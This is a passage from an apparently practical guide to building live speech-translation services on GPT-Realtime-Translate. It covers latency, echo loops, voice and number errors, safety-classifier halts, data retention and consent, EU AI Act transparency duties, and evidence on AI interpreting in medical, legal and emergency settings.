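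When the delay grows, people usually start talking over the translation. Over a WebSocket, the application can count the audio it has received but not yet played. Fifty waiting deltas contain ten seconds of speech, and playing the audio 10% faster clears that backlog in about 100 seconds. If nothing is waiting and the translation is still late, the delay comes from the model or the network. In that case, it is best to first show a message on the speaker's screen asking them to pause, then start a new session at the next break.

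When every call slows down at once, or new sessions fail to open, the likely cause is an overloaded server (which Deng and colleagues apparently encountered in their tests) or the customer's usage limit. The application should retry after one second, then two, then four, adding a small random wait each time so that callers' sessions don't all retry at once.

A support line needs a fallback, such as a second translation service or a telephone interpreter, because retrying won't fix every failed call. For *WIGVO*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) made 155 phone calls between Korean and English with an earlier OpenAI speech model. Three failed, one each because of the phone provider, a browser disconnection and an error on OpenAI's server.

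### Echoes and mixed voices

A phone line can carry the translated voice back to the application, which then translates it again. Kim and colleagues found that without a safeguard, eight of ten test calls looped through increasingly distorted paraphrases until someone intervened. Software that checked the incoming audio for the outgoing speech cut this to three in ten, but it also raised false alarms.

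Kim and colleagues replaced the incoming phone audio with silence while the translation played, letting through only sounds loud enough to be a person talking. None of the 147 completed calls looped, and the people on the phone still interrupted 354 times. The researchers placed those calls themselves, though, and found that a volume threshold set too high missed soft voices. GPT-Realtime-Translate talks for longer stretches than a model that starts only after the speaker finishes, so the same method would probably delete quiet remarks, such as a murmured "no", more often.

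Video meetings have a similar problem. *Meeting SDK*, by tajos.si, describes a translation program for Zoom that played the translation through a separate application. When users listened on open speakers, their microphones sent the translated voice back into the meeting. Zoom's echo canceller couldn't remove that voice because it had no copy of sound played outside Zoom. Headphones solve this, as does playing the translation inside the meeting software where possible.

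Sharing one phone on a table between two people is harder. In *Bidirectional Realtime Translation translates single utterance into multiple languages*, tleyden connected one microphone to two sessions, one for each direction. English speech came out in both German and English, with the voices overlapping. Wiro warns that the model may instead stay quiet when someone is already speaking the target language, so developers can't count on either behaviour.

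A forum reply advised tleyden to give each session only one speaker's audio. With a single microphone, the application could show a button for each person that sends the sound to that person's session and silence to the other. People then have to take turns, which also keeps two voices out of the same session.

### Voices that change and mistakes that sound right

The voice can distract listeners. In *Gpt-realtime-translate bugs & feedback*, a developer who liked the model's speed and accuracy complained that every 30 to 45 seconds the voice became excited and almost yelled, though the speaker was calm. At other times it faded or seemed to change into someone else's. This is one user's experience, but OpenAI offers no voice setting that would prevent it. An audio limiter, which turns down sudden loud sounds, can protect people's ears, but the engineer may still hear an angry tone and get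 the wrong idea about the customer.

The same developer found missing spaces in the transcript, such as "camewhen", and traced them to OpenAI's output. A few joined words in the captions therefore don't prove that the application is assembling the deltas incorrectly.

A wrong number is harder to notice. The engineer hears "fifty thousand euros" in a clear, confident voice and has no reason to doubt it. If the source transcript is on, the application can compare its figures with those in the translated text and ask the speaker to repeat any that differ. A false alarm takes only a few seconds to resolve. The comparison misses errors that appear in both texts, so people should also read prices and dates back to each other.

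Names are worse, because a program can't easily match a name across two languages. In *Seeking guidance on building a low-latency AI-powered simultaneous interpretation platform*, victor found GPT-Realtime-Translate's quality and delay excellent for conferences but needed a glossary. GPT-Realtime-2.1 handled the terms much better with a glossary in its instructions, but it was less fluent, paused and behaved more like an assistant. An event that depends on exact names may be better off with a person correcting the captions.

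### What listeners should be able to control

OpenAI recommends giving users controls for the original audio, translated audio, subtitles, mute and volume, and showing a notice when the translation is reconnecting, delayed or unavailable.

The original audio is useful even to someone who doesn't understand the language. If the customer is still talking but the translation has stopped, the engineer knows that something is missing. The engineer can also hear the customer's tone of voice, and can follow the original when the customer switches to English and the model stays silent. Many people will want the original at perhaps a fifth of the translation's volume, which requires a separate volume slider for each.

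Subtitles help people who are deaf or in a noisy room, and they keep numbers on the screen long enough to check. Also showing the original text helps anyone who knows a little of both languages. Once the delay passes a set limit, say eight seconds, the application should display a notice such as "Translation is running late, please wait." This stops people from repeating themselves, which would delay the translation further. Phone callers need a short recorded message in their own language instead.

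### When OpenAI stops a session

OpenAI runs classifiers on Realtime API sessions to detect harmful content, and may halt a conversation that breaks its rules. For an assistant, this mainly prevents the model from giving dangerous answers. But an interpreter repeats what other people say, so an accurate translation has to include a customer's threat to an engineer or a patient's description of an overdose.

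OpenAI's announcement, translation guide and safety guide don't explain whether the classifiers allow for this. Developers should assume that a speaker's own words could end a session. The people on the call would hear the translation stop, and the guide gives no error code to tell the application why. A service that expects distressing conversations should ask OpenAI for a written answer and have a person ready to take over. Restarting automatically each time is unwise because repeated violations can count against the whole organisation.

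A safety identifier, a code for each end user, lets OpenAI act against one person instead of blocking everyone who uses the application. OpenAI recommends it but doesn't require it. A server sends the identifier in the `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier` header when connecting or when requesting a client secret for a browser.

The identifier should stay the same for each person without revealing who they are, so OpenAI suggests hashing an email address or internal user ID, which turns it into a fixed string of characters. Phone numbers need more care, because somebody could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret key prevents this:

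```python
safety_id = hmac.new(SECRET, phone_number.encode(), "sha256").hexdigest()
```

On the pump call, the session that translates the customer should carry the customer's identifier, and the session that translates the engineer should carry the engineer's. If a hotel uses one identifier for its reception tablet, one guest's requests could make the tablet lose access. *Safety checks* says OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. That guide is mainly about GPT-5 and later text models, and the blocks it describes currently concern suspicious biology or chemistry requests, so an ordinary support line is unlikely to be blocked.

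OpenAI also requires developers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI unless this is already obvious, which it often isn't on a phone call with a natural-sounding voice.

### Privacy and consent

OpenAI doesn't train its models on data sent through the API unless the customer opts in. But by default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. These logs may contain what people said. OpenAI's *Your data* describes two ways to keep customer content out of the logs, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention. Both need OpenAI's approval.

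The retention table on that page doesn't list the live translation endpoint. The closest match is `/v1/realtime`, which has 30 days of logs and the option of zero retention. The row for `/v1/audio/translations`, which has no abuse logs, is easy to mistake for live translation, but it covers the older service for recorded speech. A customer who needs zero retention for live translation should ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that it applies.

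OpenAI lists GPT-Realtime-Translate by name for data residency, so the 10% surcharge applies. A European customer must first get approval for one of the special retention arrangements and sign a contract amendment, then connect the application through `eu.api.openai.com`. OpenAI offers both storage and processing within the region for Europe and the United States, but only storage for Japan and the United Kingdom.

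Even then, some data can leave Europe. The arrangement doesn't cover account and usage data, or anything that travels abroad because of where a user is. On the pump call, for example, the engineer's audio starts in Japan and the translated speech goes back there. The phone provider also has its own rules.

Consent rules vary by jurisdiction. German criminal law forbids recording a private conversation without permission, and California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. Even if a company saves nothing, it still sends the conversation to OpenAI, which may log it, so telling users "we don't record calls" would be misleading. EU data protection law also requires a legal basis for processing the call and a contract with any company that processes it on the business's behalf.

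One announcement can cover disclosure and much of the consent problem: "A computer program run by an outside company will translate this call. It can make mistakes, and the company may keep what you say for up to 30 days. Press 1 to continue or 2 for a human interpreter." The application should play this in the caller's language before opening a session. A lawyer should check the wording for each country.

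### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets out duties to tell people about AI, began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Three of these duties could matter for live translation.

- **Telling people they are interacting with AI.** This duty falls on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market. It covers systems built for a genuine two-way exchange with a person, as Burges Salmon's *EU AI Act transparency guidance lands* explains. A translator passes on a conversation and doesn't take part in it. The Commission's draft guidelines in May put automated translation tools outside this duty, according to Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*. Developers should check whether the final July text still does.
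- **Marking artificial audio and text so that software can recognise it.** Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, and newer ones had to comply from the start, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). GPT-Realtime-Translate came out in May, so if the duty covers it, the extra time has just run out. The Act exempts systems that don't substantially alter the meaning of their input, which might help a translator, but the synthetic voice is new.
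- **Labelling deepfakes.** This duty falls on whoever uses the system, and the December extension never applied to it. A translated speech in a voice like the speaker's could convince an audience that the speaker knows Spanish. A plain label on the stream or recording avoids the problem.

A company that sells a translation application under its own name may count as a provider as well as OpenAI's customer. If it launched the application in September, it couldn't use the December extension. OpenAI's translation guide doesn't mention any mark in the output, so the company should ask OpenAI whether one exists and whether it survives conversion to phone audio.

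OpenAI's rules require disclosure, so the announcement at the start of a call is needed despite this uncertainty.

### Medical, legal and emergency conversations

Researchers have recently compared AI with human interpreters in medicine, but they did not test GPT-Realtime-Translate. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack et al., 2026) compared the two on 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to patients, translated into six languages. Professional translators put the results back into English, and a clinician who didn't know which method had produced each translation judged whether the errors mattered medically.

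Google Translate made a clinically significant error in 33.3% of the passages, and the interpreters in 4.8%. In one such error, "sciatica" became "cyst". The app did better in Spanish and Vietnamese (14.3%) than in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili (42.9%).

If a visit contains ten such passages and errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error is about 98% with the app (1 − (1 − 0.333)¹⁰) and 39% with an interpreter. Both figures may be too high for real visits, where people can ask questions. The interpreters worked from recordings, so they couldn't ask any. They had also completed only a four-week course, and none held the national certification.

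A hospital's own system did better in a more controlled test. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used three scripted ear, nose and throat appointments in English and Spanish. Nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings from certified interpreters and from LingualAI, a cascade built at the same university. They were not told which recordings were which.

| Average rating out of 5 | Interpreters | LingualAI |
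| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical terms | 4.81 | 4.75 |
| Meaning | 4.82 | 4.70 |
| Clarity | 4.88 | 4.36 |
| Fluency | 4.86 | 3.72 |
| Confidence in clinical use | 4.82 | 4.22 |

The researchers decided in advance to accept a gap of up to 0.3 points. LingualAI met this standard for terms and meaning but not for the other three measures. The raters agreed only moderately with each other. The study also used actors' scripts, which lack the hesitations in the recordings Feinberg and colleagues used. Singh and colleagues recommend using LingualAI as an aid when interpreters are hard to get, and involving an interpreter when the stakes are higher.

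Results also depend heavily on the system and the languages, so a good result for one combination doesn't guarantee a good result for another. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, a study of heart and lung consultations, cites Rao and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT did better than Google Translate in Spanish but worse in Vietnamese, and that its Russian translations were poor. The study's own results were promising, but its authors still don't regard AI as a replacement for professional interpreters.

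Several laws require a qualified person, however well the software scores on tests. In the United States, a 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals and clinics that receive federal money to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one. It also requires a qualified human to review machine-translated text when accuracy is essential, but nobody can review live speech before the patient hears it.

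The Court Interpreters Act calls for certified or otherwise qualified interpreters in federal court cases that the US government brings. The EU's Directive 2010/64 gives criminal suspects who don't speak the language a right to interpretation good enough for a fair trial, and a right to complain if it isn't. A lawyer could use GPT-Realtime-Translate to arrange an appointment with a client, but it isn't suitable for a police interview or a plea.

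The case for AI interpreting is strongest where the alternative is no interpreter. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in health care, notes that human interpreters are often scarce, late or expensive, and that even imperfect machine interpreting often reassures patients. A translation that is usually right is better than relying on gestures or a patient's child, as a nurse at a rural clinic may otherwise have to do at night.

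The reply is that AI tends to be weakest where interpreters are scarcest. Google Translate made the most errors in four less common languages, none of which GPT-Realtime-Translate can speak. A fluent voice can also reassure staff enough that they stop looking for an interpreter, which gestures are unlikely to do. *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a critique of automatic scores for interpreting, suggests that apps work only if people change how they talk. A frightened patient can't learn to use short, plain sentences the way staff can.

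A clinic can reasonably use AI as a stopgap while someone calls a telephone interpreter. Staff should ask one short question at a time and have the patient repeat any instruction. The repetition catches most wrong numbers, but the model may hide a mistake by translating a wrong word back into the right one. Staff should wait for the interpreter to get consent for surgery, give a diagnosis or explain a new medicine, unless waiting is more dangerous.

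Errors, delays and interruptions matter more in emergency calls. A wrong house number can send the ambulance to the wrong address, nearly 11 seconds can pass between a question and its answer, and a caller describing violence might trigger a safety halt. The dispatcher should bring in a human interpreter immediately and use the model, if at all, only until the interpreter joins the call.
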